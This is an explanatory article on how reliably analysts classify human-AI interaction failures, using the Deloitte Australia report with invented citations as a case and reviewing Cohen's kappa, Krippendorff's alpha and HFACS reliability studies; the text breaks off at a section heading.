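# Reliability of taxonomies used to classify human-AI interaction failures

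## What is being classified and how agreement is measured

A taxonomy of human-AI interaction failures is a set of defined categories for sorting incidents, which are events where an AI system played a part in harm or near harm. Researchers and editors of incident databases use these taxonomies to count failures, compare them and argue about what needs fixing. The counts mean little unless different analysts tend to put the same incident in the same category. Statisticians call this inter-rater agreement, and medicine and the social sciences had standard ways to measure it decades before there were public records of AI incidents.

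One well-documented incident shows why agreement is hard to get. In December 2024 the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software the department uses to enforce the obligations of people on welfare. Deloitte's 237-page report, dated 4 July 2025, cited research that does not exist. The department had already published the report when Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that it credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes him as saying afterwards that the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret".

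More errors turned up. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released emails in which a journalist asked about two sentences that Deloitte had attributed to a "Justice Davis" of the Federal Court. The judge's name is Davies, and the order contains neither those sentences nor paragraphs 25 and 26, where Deloitte placed them. In three places, Deloitte gave the case number of an unrelated migration case. The department published a corrected version in October, and Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte stood by its findings and recommendations but refunded a little over A$97,000, as CFO Dive reported.

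Most of what is known about how the errors got in comes from a letter that Deloitte sent on 2 September 2025 and that the Department of Finance (2025) released under freedom-of-information law. The department had agreed to the use of generative AI only for analysing computer code. Near the end of the job, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool built on OpenAI's models to shorten an existing summary of a court case. They gave the software the full source list and the draft citations and told it to complete them according to a style guide. Deloitte wrote that everyone on the team had been trained, including on the need to check all output against the sources, and that reviewers did check it. The reviewers corrected some errors but missed others.

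### Three readings of one incident

Suppose that analysts have to put this incident into one of three categories:

- Overreliance: a person accepted or delegated to an AI system more than its performance warranted, and harm followed.
- Inconsistency: the AI system behaved differently in like cases, or contradicted itself, and people could not predict it.
- Unpreparedness: the people or organisation lacked the training, procedure or fallback needed when the AI system failed.

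These are working categories, not the top level of a published taxonomy, though each resembles categories in the literature. The Deloitte report fits all three reasonably well.

Overreliance is the obvious way to classify the Deloitte case in Australia. Staff gave a language model a task at which such models are known to invent things, and its output went into the report. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) defines overreliance as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, whether by accepting wrong output or by delegating what one should not. The paper treats overreliance as a behaviour rather than an attitude, so an analyst needs to know only what the Deloitte team did with the output, not how much they trusted the tool. In a similar example from the paper, lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to cases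 that a model had made up.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) gives a different definition, under which a user is over-reliant when following AI advice on a problem the user would solve more effectively alone. Deloitte's staff probably meet this definition too, because they had the complete source list and could have copied from it. But Hunter and colleagues leave it to the organisation to specify what counts as more effective, and a firm that put enough weight on speed could conclude from the same footnotes that the staff were not over-reliant.

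The evidence for inconsistency comes from a spreadsheet, released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, that records a footnote-by-footnote check of the report's references. The checkers marked footnotes 4, 6 and 8 "Accurate" but could not find the works cited in footnotes 5, 7 and 10. If the tool handled all six, it did the same job well and badly within a few pages, and readers could not tell the good footnotes from the bad by their appearance. That would meet the working definition of inconsistency.

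The evidence in the spreadsheet does not meet a stricter definition. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency as a system behaving the same way when someone runs it several times under identical conditions, but the spreadsheet covers one finished document and no repeated runs. On the paper's measure, a system that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent. The paper treats whether failure can be foreseen as a separate property, predictability, while the working definition combines the two. The spreadsheet also doesn't record which footnotes the software had touched, and a tired person could have made some of the flagged errors, such as swapping two authors' first names.

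To decide whether the case shows unpreparedness, an analyst would have to choose between two letters from Deloitte. In September, the firm said that its staff were trained and that a review had taken place but had not caught everything. In October, its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). An analyst who had only the September letter might reject unpreparedness because training and a procedure were both in place, or might decide that the procedure was too weak for the job. An analyst with the October letter would have to decide whether Deloitte lacked a procedure if it had one that nobody followed, which the definition above does not settle.

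On 1 July, three days before the date on the final report, an official at the client department emailed a list of problems with the draft. It included three footnote links that led to "page not found", which the list described as formatting issues. A dead link is weak evidence that a source was invented, and these may have had an innocent explanation. But an analyst inclined to classify the failure as unpreparedness could fairly ask why neither organisation had a step for confirming that the cited works existed.

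Careful analysts could reach any of these readings. The readings diverge at identifiable points, and a codebook (the written definitions, decision rules and examples that analysts follow) can resolve some of the differences. Its writers could rule, for instance, that an unfollowed procedure counts as overreliance by the person who skipped it, or that analysts should code the failure nearest in time to the harm. They would also have to specify which documents analysts read, because someone working from Gorton's apology and someone working from the September letter are not really classifying the same thing. Researchers disagree about whether better rules are enough or whether some incidents belong in more than one category however good the rules are.

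### Causes and harms

Overreliance, inconsistency and unpreparedness all describe why something went wrong. Many taxonomies of AI incidents instead classify the resulting harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides the main schemes into those that classify causes and those that classify harms. The first group includes the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which analysts use to record an AI system's purpose, its technology and the technical fault that led to the misbehaviour. It also includes the causal taxonomy from MIT's AI Risk Repository. The second group includes the AI Harm Framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, with categories such as financial loss and damage to physical health, and the domain taxonomy from MIT's repository.

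Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built both MIT schemes in *The AI Risk Repository*. For the causal taxonomy, an analyst records which entity caused the risk (a human, an AI system, or "other", which includes the interaction between them), whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains, from discrimination to the safety of AI systems.

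The Deloitte report already has labels in several public schemes. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, lists it as *Incident 1193*, and software assigned it categories from both MIT taxonomies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists it as *Deloitte Refunds Australia After AI-Generated Report Errors* (2025) in a monitor that classifies news stories automatically. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, by Wang, Xiao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026), derives a taxonomy of breakdowns between people and AI agents from 695 incidents and uses the Deloitte case as an example.

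| Source of the label | What the scheme sorts | Label for the Deloitte report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, MIT causal taxonomy | Causes | AI; unintentional; post-deployment |
| AI Incident Database, MIT domain taxonomy | Hazards and harms | False or misleading information |
| OECD | Harms | Economic/property; reputational |
| Wang and colleagues | Breakdowns between person and agent | Failure goes undetected |

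All four rows in the table can be true together, because an AI system can unintentionally cause a failure that goes undetected and leads to reputational harm. Most of the differences between the rows are therefore not disagreements, and comparing the first row with the third would not show that the two databases conflict. Agreement is only worth measuring between analysts who answered the same question using the same list of categories.

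Causes and harms are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. Sidhu and colleagues treat the MIT domain taxonomy as a harm scheme, yet its subdomains include "Overreliance and unsafe use" and "Lack of capability or robustness", which most people would regard as reasons for harm rather than kinds of it. These two are the closest published categories to overreliance and inconsistency as defined above. The closest to unpreparedness is "Governance failure", but the match is looser because that subdomain covers regulation and oversight failing to keep up with AI, not one firm's checking of footnotes. An analyst who applies the domain taxonomy to the Deloitte report therefore has to choose between two labels on the same list, one describing the output (false information) and the other describing how people used it (overreliance). The software behind the database entry assigned the first,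 but a second label would have been legitimate because Slattery and colleagues do not regard the domains as mutually exclusive.

Even a single entry can mix the two kinds of question. The OECD page lists the harm types as economic and reputational, but the machine-written explanation a few lines above classifies the event as an incident because of harm to rights and legal obligations, a type not on that list.

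### Reliability and validity

Agreement between analysts is a form of reliability, which is separate from validity, or whether the category describes what really happened. The Deloitte affair illustrates the difference. In a letter of 8 September, part of a second set of papers from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the department's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised when the errors first came to light and had said the trouble was limited to poorly transcribed citations and references. She wrote that no one had told the department that generative AI was the cause. Deloitte had claimed otherwise in its letter to the Department of Finance, and she asked the firm to correct the point.

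Ten analysts classifying the incident in late August, with only the transcription story to go on, would probably all have called it a clerical error. They would have agreed perfectly and been wrong, or at least missed what made it an AI incident. Shared training can have the same effect, since analysts who have learned the same mistaken rule will all apply it.

If the categories are mutually exclusive and two analysts choose different ones for the same incident, at least one of them must be wrong, so poor agreement limits how accurate the labels can be on average. High agreement, however, does not guarantee any minimum level of accuracy. Researchers still report agreement far more readily than accuracy, because they need only a second analyst to measure it. To measure accuracy, they need an independent account of what happened, and the public record of most incidents is a handful of news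 stories.

### From percentage agreement to Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is the share of incidents on which two analysts chose the same label. Take 100 incidents and one question, whether each is a case of overreliance. Analyst A and analyst B work separately, with these results:

| | B: overreliance | B: not overreliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: overreliance | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: not overreliance | 10 | 60 | 70 |
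| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two analysts agree on 80 of the 100 incidents (20 that both label "overreliance" and 60 that neither does), so percentage agreement is 80%, or 0.80. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance. Each analyst applies the label to 30% of incidents. If both assigned it at random at that rate, without reading the incidents, they would both say yes in 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of cases and both say no in 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, so they would still agree on 0.58 of cases, or 58 incidents out of 100.

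Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes this chance agreement out:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is the analysts' agreement above chance, 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. The denominator is the most agreement above chance they could have reached, 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. Kappa is therefore 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which puts their agreement roughly halfway between chance and perfect. A kappa of 1 means they always agreed, 0 means they agreed no more often than expected by chance, and negative values, which are rare, mean they agreed less often than that.

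A safety team might plan a training course around the 30 incidents in the table that analyst A labeled as overreliance, but analyst B gave only 20 of them that label. At least one analyst applied the label to 40 incidents, and both applied it to only half of these. The overall agreement rate reaches 80% mostly because neither analyst applied the label to the other 60 incidents.

With three categories, the formula stays the same, but the expected term becomes the sum of three products, one for each category. The method also works for intra-rater agreement, where the same analyst labels the items again later. In an example from *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching text from the University of York, 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren said whether they had ever smoked, once on a questionnaire and once in an interview. The two answers matched for 86 of them (91%), and kappa was 0.80.

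Kappa's value depends partly on how common a category is, and some statisticians think it understates agreement as badly as the raw percentage overstates it. One sensible response is to report both. *Assessing human–nature connection*, a study of a tool for auditing wetland sites, does this.

Several related measures handle cases that basic kappa cannot. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale, so "moderate" against "severe" is a smaller disagreement than "minor" against "severe". Fleiss' kappa allows more than two analysts. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of analysts, missing labels, and ordered or numerical data as well as categories. In their usual forms, all of these measures assume one label per incident. If analysts can assign several, they need either other measures or a separate yes-or-no calculation for each category.

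### Reading a kappa value

*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) provides the verbal labels that nearly everyone uses to make kappa values easier to interpret. Values below 0 are "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and 0.81 to 1 "almost perfect". By this scale, the two analysts above reached moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.52.

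The bands are a convention, and there is no mathematical reason to put a boundary between 0.60 and 0.61. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors classify broken shoulders, applies the scale but acknowledges that its categories are arbitrary. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* argues that what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for. Moderate agreement may be enough for a rough count of the kinds of failure in the news, but it is a weak basis for deciding whether a particular firm should retrain its staff or replace its software.

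Researchers still treat the bands as thresholds. In *SoK*, Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of what influences the response to cybersecurity incidents, and they considered its quality acceptable if two independently completed versions reached a kappa of 0.61. The analysts in the worked example would fall short of that, but resolving four of their twenty disagreements would be enough to reach it. If they agreed that two of the four cases were overreliance and two were not, and each still used the label 30 times, kappa would rise to 0.62 and the verdict would change from "moderate" to "substantial".

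Sampling error is larger than that. With 100 incidents, an approximate 95% confidence interval around 0.52 runs from about 0.34 to 0.71, or from "fair" to "substantial" agreement. Two studies of the same taxonomy, with equally competent analysts, could get results in different bands by chance alone.

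## The view that trained analysts agree well enough

The most optimistic view comes from people in aviation safety who think that trained analysts can classify human failures consistently if the categories are few and clearly defined. Most of them have in mind HFACS, the scheme that Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) presented in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*. Scott Shappell worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration and Douglas Wiegmann for the University of Illinois, and they first developed HFACS for the US Navy and Marine Corps.

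In *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, Wiegmann and Shappell (2001) argued that accident databases recorded mechanical failures more clearly than human error. When a part breaks, engineers test the wreckage and record the cause under well-defined headings, so anyone can later look up which parts fail most. Human causes were recorded in terms that were "often ill-defined", so nobody could count them usefully, and safety programmes were based on fashion and intuition instead. If that is right, analysts disagree mostly because their vocabulary is vague, which can be fixed.

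### How HFACS works

HFACS builds on the "Swiss cheese" model of the psychologist James Reason, in which an organisation has several layers of defence, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Shappell and Wiegmann thought the model was sound but of little use to investigators, because Reason had never specified what the holes were. They drew up a list from more than 300 naval aviation accidents, then refined it with data from the other US services and civil authorities. It has four levels, starting with the one closest to the accident:

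- Unsafe acts are what the person doing the job did wrong. Skill-based errors are lapses of attention, memory or technique in routine work. In a decision error, the person carries out a plan as intended, but the plan is wrong. Perceptual errors are misjudgements of things like distance or altitude. Violations are wilful departures from the rules, either routine (management tolerates them) or exceptional (it doesn't).
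- Preconditions for unsafe acts cover the physical and technological environment, the person's mental state, physiological state and physical or mental limitations, communication within the team, and fitness for duty.
- Unsafe supervision covers inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations (such as giving a crew a job beyond its ability), failure to correct a known problem, and violations by supervisors themselves.
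- Organisational influences cover the management of resources, the organisation's climate and its processes.

Ergai (2013) tested a version with 19 categories in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*. The version in Wiegmann and Shappell's 2001 report had 17 because it lacked the two categories for the environment. Another common version has 18 because it treats all violations by operators as one category.

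Analysts apply these labels to causal factors, and an accident usually has several. An HFACS analyst studying the Deloitte report would therefore first list the things that went wrong, for example that staff accepted references from a language model and that reviewers missed some of the false ones, and then classify each separately.

To classify a factor, the analyst picks a level and then a category within it. One statement in Ergai's test describes a mechanic who selected the wrong procedure to fix a hydraulic pump. The mechanic did the work in person, so this is an unsafe act. Nothing suggests a deliberate breach of the rules, so it is an error rather than a violation. The mechanic meant to use that procedure and did not misread or misjudge anything, which leaves decision error. If the mechanic had chosen the right procedure but forgotten a step, it would have been a skill-based error.

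### A test with 125 safety professionals

The best evidence for the optimistic view is the test from Ergai's dissertation, which Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) also published in *Safety Science*. This evidence is not independent, because Shappell and Wiegmann co-wrote the paper, Shappell was one of Ergai's advisers, and HFACS Inc. taught the participants. Ergai did keep the instructors away from the test questions.

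The participants were 125 safety professionals from various industries who had just finished a two-day HFACS workshop. Each classified 95 one-sentence causal factors, five for each category, which Ergai had taken from real accident reports. Two weeks later, 59 of them repeated the test at home or at work. The figures below come from Ergai's dissertation. Krippendorff's alpha has the same scale as kappa.

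| Comparison | Choice of level | Choice of category |
|---|---|---|
| Different analysts, straight after training | 85% (alpha 0.79) | 69% (alpha 0.67) |
| Different analysts, two weeks later | 85% (alpha 0.80) | 68% (alpha 0.66) |
| Same analyst, two weeks apart | 90% (alpha 0.87) | 78% (alpha 0.77) |

The correction for chance is small for categories, since two people guessing among the 19 categories would match only about one time in 19. The correction is larger for the four levels, where they would match about 27% of the time.

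A score of 0.67 counts as "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. Krippendorff's own guideline is stricter, with thresholds of 0.80 for reliable data and 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Ergai and colleagues concluded that the results support the reliability of HFACS. That seems fair for the four levels, but the result for the 19 categories only just reaches Krippendorff's lower threshold. Excluding the five participants who agreed least with everyone else raised agreement on categories by only about one percentage point, so a few careless participants don't explain the result.

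The average also hides large differences between categories. These are the alphas for each one, with agreement between analysts taken from the first session:

| Level | Category | Between analysts | Same analyst twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based error | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| | Decision error | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| | Perceptual error | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| | Routine violation | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| | Exceptional violation | 0.63 | 0.75 |
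| Preconditions | Physical environment | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| | Technological environment | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| | Adverse mental state | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| | Adverse physiological state | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| | Physical or mental limitations | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| | Communication and planning | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| | Fitness for duty | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Supervision | Inadequate supervision | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| | Planned inappropriate operations | 0.49 | 0.64 |
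| | Failure to correct a known problem | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| | Supervisory violation | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Organisation | Resource management | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| | Organisational climate | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| | Organisational process | 0.69 | 0.80 |

For whole levels, alpha between analysts was 0.82 for unsafe acts, 0.80 for both preconditions and organisational influences, and 0.73 for supervision.

Analysts agreed most when the statement more or less named the category. About 98% of them put a destructive hailstorm under physical environment, and 99% put one shift's failure to warn the next about a hazard under communication. They agreed less when they had to guess what someone was thinking. Only 66% called the mechanic's wrong procedure a decision error, while 31% called it skill-based. The distinction depends on how much conscious thought the mechanic gave to the choice, which a single sentence doesn't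 reveal.

Other disagreements were about a person's role. One statement described the captain of the fishing vessel *Katmai*, who kept fishing despite forecasts of severe weather. Decision error was the most common label at 40%, followed by supervisory violation at 22% and exceptional violation at 14%. A captain both does the job and supervises others doing it, but HFACS puts operators and supervisors on different levels.

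The 59 analysts who took the test twice also changed their own classifications of more than a fifth of the statements, on average, within two weeks. Much of the disagreement between analysts may therefore come from individuals wavering over hard cases rather than from analysts interpreting the definitions differently from one another.

Analysts would probably agree less in everyday work than they did in this test. Ergai gave each category the same number of statements, but in most of the industries the dissertation reviews, skill-based errors are the most common unsafe acts and decision errors often come second. Both are among the five categories with the lowest agreement. Ergai had also tested the statements on ten graduate students and reworded confusing ones, and the participants did not have to find the causal factors in a report themselves.

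### Studies by other researchers

HFACS's developers had reported good agreement from the start. Ergai reports that kappa rose from 0.65–0.70 in early tests on military accidents to 0.93–0.95 in later ones, probably because the developers kept improving the definitions. In a much larger study of civil accidents, five analysts classified more than 6,000 causal factors with an average kappa of 0.72. But the reviewers Beaubien and Baker objected in 2002 that only the developers had evaluated the scheme.

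Li and Harris (2005), who had not helped to build HFACS, partly answered that objection in *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents*. They wanted to know whether HFACS would work in a country with a different culture from that of the United States. An instructor pilot and an aviation psychologist independently classified the causes of 523 accidents in the Republic of China (Taiwan) Air Force between 1978 and 2002, using the 18-category version.

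Kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.83 across the 18 categories and was above 0.60 for 14 of them. Simple agreement ranged from 72% to 96%. Ergai's values for individual categories ranged from 0.46 to 0.82, almost the same as these kappa values, although Ergai had many more analysts, a different mix of industries and a slightly different statistic. Li and Harris's material was more realistic, since the causes occurred as often as they did in the air force's own accidents. But they had only two analysts, both aviation specialists, and agreement between two people is weak evidence that a third would agree with them.

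Li and Harris then used the classifications to look for statistical links between the levels. In *Pilot error and its relationship with higher organizational levels* (Li and Harris, 2006), they found, for instance, that poor decisions high in the organisation tended to go with failures of supervision. The founders had hoped better definitions would make this sort of analysis possible. Because the paper covers the same 523 accidents, it is not a second test of reliability.

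Other researchers have since adapted the scheme to their own industries. For *Human Error in Commercial Fishing Vessel Accidents* (Zohorsky, 2020), four volunteers learned a version of HFACS for fishing vessels and used it to classify ten years of fatal accidents.

The same method can also work with a different taxonomy. In *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026), two human-factors specialists used a coding manual to sort 59 events at nuclear plants into three categories: procedure problems, interface problems, and combinations of the two. Kappa was between 0.82 and 0.89. They disagreed on eight events and resolved those by reviewing the evidence together. In several of the eight, the event report mentioned an interface flaw, but it was unclear whether the flaw had contributed to the event. Agreement was higher than in almost any of the HFACS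 studies, but choosing among three categories is easier than choosing among 19, and both analysts were experts.

### The argument from training

People who hold this view usually blame low agreement on poor preparation. In their 2015 review, *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell linked higher reliability to more training and fewer changes to the original scheme. Ergai similarly explains the much lower agreement that Olsen found among analysts who had taught themselves HFACS from a workbook.

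Better teaching could plausibly have prevented some of the mistakes in Ergai's data. One statement described a shift supervisor as "mentally tired", and 11% of participants filed it under physiological state, apparently because they missed the word "mentally". Many were unsure how to classify a badly laid-out plant, and the instructor confirmed that the course had not covered examples like that. Ergai recommends a course that concentrates on the categories people tend to confuse, and a flowchart that helps analysts choose the level and category one question at a time.

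The study cannot show how much the training helped, because everyone in it had taken the same kind of workshop. Ergai cites earlier research in which classroom-trained raters agreed more than untrained ones, and proposes a trial comparing the new course with ordinary HFACS training and with no training. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know whether the 69% agreement on categories came more from the two days of teaching or from how easy many of the statements were.

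Training can also make analysts agree by teaching them a convention. Ergai's rule is to classify what the statement literally describes, not its causes or consequences. One statement described a technical worker who lacked the skills for the job. Half of the participants followed the rule and chose physical or mental limitations, while 15% chose inadequate supervision and 16% chose resource management, presumably because someone had hired the worker or failed to train them. Ergai treats those answers as coding errors, and better training would probably reduce them. But an organisation trying to prevent accidents might well want to know who had put an unqualified person in the job.

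## The view that agreement breaks down when analysts name specific causes

Critics of HFACS argue that analysts agree on what did not cause an accident, and sometimes on the broad level at which things went wrong, but disagree on the specific cause that a remedy would address. An organisation can't do much with the finding that an accident involved an unsafe act. To prevent another, it needs to know which act, and what led to it. In the Deloitte case, for instance, anyone could rule out a cyberattack. It is much harder to tell whether the reviewers trusted the software too much or lacked a proper way to check it, and the firm would have to respond differently to each.

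### A scheme with 147 codes

In 2005 the US armed services agreed to use a common version of HFACS, known as DOD-HFACS. Some researchers had found the original too coarse to suggest remedies, so the designers added a layer of 147 "nanocodes" below the categories. An analyst who finds a skill-based error, for example, then chooses from six nanocodes, including "checklist error" and "breakdown in visual scan".

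O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, tested the scheme on 123 Navy and Marine Corps aviators. They were training as aviation safety officers, who help investigate accidents, so they were among the scheme's intended users. Each read a summary of one real accident, in either a fixed-wing aircraft or a helicopter, and decided which nanocodes applied. The exercise counted towards their course grade.

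O'Connor measured agreement on each code with a statistic called rwg, which compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random answers would produce. For a yes-or-no question, it is 1 minus the variance of the answers divided by 0.25. If 70% of raters apply a code, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and rwg is 0.16. O'Connor considered 0.60 or higher acceptable, which requires about 89% of raters or more to give the same answer, yes or no.

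| | Fixed-wing accident | Helicopter accident |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 58 | 65 |
| Codes that at least half the raters applied | 7 | 10 |
| Of these, codes with acceptable agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the remaining codes with acceptable agreement | 72% | 88% |
| Codes that the experts applied | 21 | 26 |
| Of these, codes that significantly more than half the raters applied | 6 | 9 |
| Of these, codes that significantly fewer than half applied | 8 | 9 |

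The threshold is so demanding that the code for inadequate command oversight fell just short in the helicopter case, even though 88% of raters chose it. But most of the 17 popular codes fell far short. In the fixed-wing case, raters split exactly in half over whether someone had ignored a caution or warning.

Agreement on the other codes was easier. O'Connor points out that a rater can dismiss 35 codes at once if the weather, the equipment and the crew's health clearly played no part.

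The experts in the table were two psychologists with experience of accident investigation, who agreed on a reference answer together. The aviators nearly always agreed with the experts' decisions to reject a code, but agreed with less than half of their decisions to apply one. The true result may be a little worse than the table shows, because two of the six matches in the fixed-wing case, on misprioritised tasks and on the risk assessment of policies, are missing from O'Connor's own list of the codes that at least half the raters chose. However, raters who missed an expert's code often picked a similar one, and the experts' consensus is not an independent record of what happened.

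The aviators had only two hours of practice with DOD-HFACS, while some of the more favourable HFACS studies provided 10 or 16 hours of training. O'Connor thinks more training would help, but suspects that even extensive training might not produce acceptable agreement because so many codes overlap.

The Navy also investigates accidents by convening a board that includes a flight surgeon and officers who know the aircraft's maintenance and operation, rather than by asking people to read a summary alone. O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, therefore divided 204 student safety officers into 30 groups and gave each group the evidence collected from one of two accidents. The groups reached at least 50% agreement on 91.0% of the codes they left unselected, but on only 14.6% of those they selected.

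*Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* (O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, 2010) reported a similar pattern when 22 military officers classified an interview with someone involved in a dangerous aviation incident. The officers reached 50% agreement on 84.4% of unselected codes and 22.5% of selected ones. This threshold is much lower than the one in the 2008 study, so the strictness of the earlier threshold cannot explain the critics' results. Part of the explanation may be that a single analyst can add a code that nobody else would consider.

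### Whether the nanocodes are to blame

Despite that 22.5%, the 22 officers had a mean Fleiss' kappa of 0.75, which is substantial on Landis and Koch's scale. An overall score can be high because it includes agreement on all the causes that nobody considered. Suppose two analysts each apply ten of the 147 codes to an accident and have five in common. They agree on those five and on the 132 that neither applied, which is 93% of the list. Yet they agree on only a third of the 15 codes that at least one of them applied. Kappa, which corrects for some of the inflation, is 0.46.

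Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, made this objection in a letter about Cohen and colleagues' review, which had listed all three DOD-HFACS studies as finding the scheme reliable. He wrote that in October 2015 the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents because DOD-HFACS was unreliable.

Shappell replied that "Nanocodes are not HFACS". He argued that organisations invent nanocodes to suit themselves, and that it was unwise to drop the whole framework when the Air Force could have cut the 147 codes. If he is right, O'Connor's studies show that one long list was badly made but do not discredit the original categories.

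Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, tested those original categories without nanocodes. Two groups of analysts, military air traffic controllers and human factors specialists, learned HFACS from a workbook at their own pace, then classified the findings of 14 incident reports. Olsen found similarly low agreement in both groups.

The detailed figures appear in a retracted paper by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2011), which has the same title as Olsen's and repeats Olsen's abstract almost word for word. It also refers to an earlier study by Olsen and Shorrock as its author's own work. The results are therefore very probably Olsen's, but the exact numbers deserve some caution.

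| | Same level (of four) | Same category (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Four controllers | 64.8% | 36.1% |
| Three specialists | 56.4% | 34.5% |
| All seven | 62% | 35.6% |

In Ergai's test of the same categories, the corresponding figures were 85% and 69%. The specialists did no better than the controllers, which is some evidence against O'Connor and Walker's suggestion that a psychologist should join accident investigations to make the coding more consistent. However, the specialists were new to HFACS, while the controllers had used an Australian version of it for an average of five years, without formal instruction.

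Both groups received reports with the findings already marked, so participants only had to choose a category for each finding. Working analysts don't have this advantage. The retracted paper cites an estimate that marking findings in advance can raise agreement by as much as 20%.

Ergai blamed the workbook for Olsen's low figures, and that may be partly right. The course took participants two to seven hours, and nobody checked how well they had understood it. But small organisations whose staff work shifts at distant sites often can't send them to a two-day workshop. If a scheme works only after such a workshop, the data they collect with it will be unreliable. A stronger objection to Olsen's study is that seven people are too few to estimate agreement precisely.

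Olsen and Shorrock (2010) had already tested the Australian Defence Force's version, HFACS-ADF, with controllers whose job included coding incident reports. According to the retracted paper, the controllers agreed on 39.9% of categories and 19.8% of the more specific "descriptors", which identify, for example, the type of skill-based error that occurred.

Some decline in agreement is unavoidable, because analysts who disagree about the category can't agree on a descriptor within it. Both sides accept that agreement falls as labels become more specific, but they differ over how far it falls and whether enough remains to guide a remedy.

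### What a reliability test should measure

Alastair Ross, Brendan Wallace and John Davies, psychologists at the University of Strathclyde, argue in *Measurement issues in taxonomic reliability* that a scheme is useful only to the extent that people can agree on which codes apply to which events. Safety researchers often fail to test this agreement, or test it with the wrong statistic.

Even careful projects can fail to measure agreement on contributing factors, the hardest part of the analysis. For *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, two researchers independently classified 40 investigations of healthcare incidents. Kappa was 0.95 for the type of incident and 0.82 for what went wrong. But only one researcher analysed each report for contributing factors, which bear most directly on a remedy. The team settled unclear cases in weekly meetings, which may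 well have improved the coding but did not measure how often two people working separately would have agreed.

Ross and colleagues' first complaint about statistics is that correlations between overall patterns of coding can hide disagreement about individual cases. Suppose one analyst labels the first five of ten AI incidents overreliance and the last five unpreparedness, and another does the reverse. Their totals match, although they disagree about every incident. Ross and Plunkett (2004), in *Reliable Qualitative Data for Safety and Risk Management*, cite root-cause data in which two patterns of coding had a correlation of 0.837 while agreement on individual cases was 0.42.

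An organisation that looks only at its totals could miss disagreement about causes for years. *The creation of a new minor event coding system* (Davies, Wallace and colleagues, 2002) examined a scheme in use in a hazardous British industry. The scheme produced replicable data, but its causal codes failed a reliability trial, and the researchers had to build a new set.

The Strathclyde group instead used the index of concordance, which is the number of agreements divided by the total number of agreements and disagreements. It excludes codes that neither analyst applied. For the two analysts who each applied ten codes and had five in common, the index is 5 / (5 + 10), or 33%, compared with 93% when every shared rejection counts as an agreement.

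They also reject corrections for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, arguing that analysts choose codes for reasons, so their agreement isn't due to chance and needs no correction. This is less convincing, because analysts who are unsure sometimes guess. Some of the 62% agreement on Olsen's four levels is probably due to chance, and the index doesn't correct for it.

Wallace and Ross, in *Taxonomic output validity*, propose reporting simple conditional probabilities instead. In the earlier example of 100 AI incidents, analyst A labelled 30 as overreliance, and analyst B gave 67% of these the same label. Of the 70 that A did not label as overreliance, B agreed on 86%. A single kappa of 0.52 hides the difference between those two figures, and that difference is what worries O'Connor.

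### The railway reporting system

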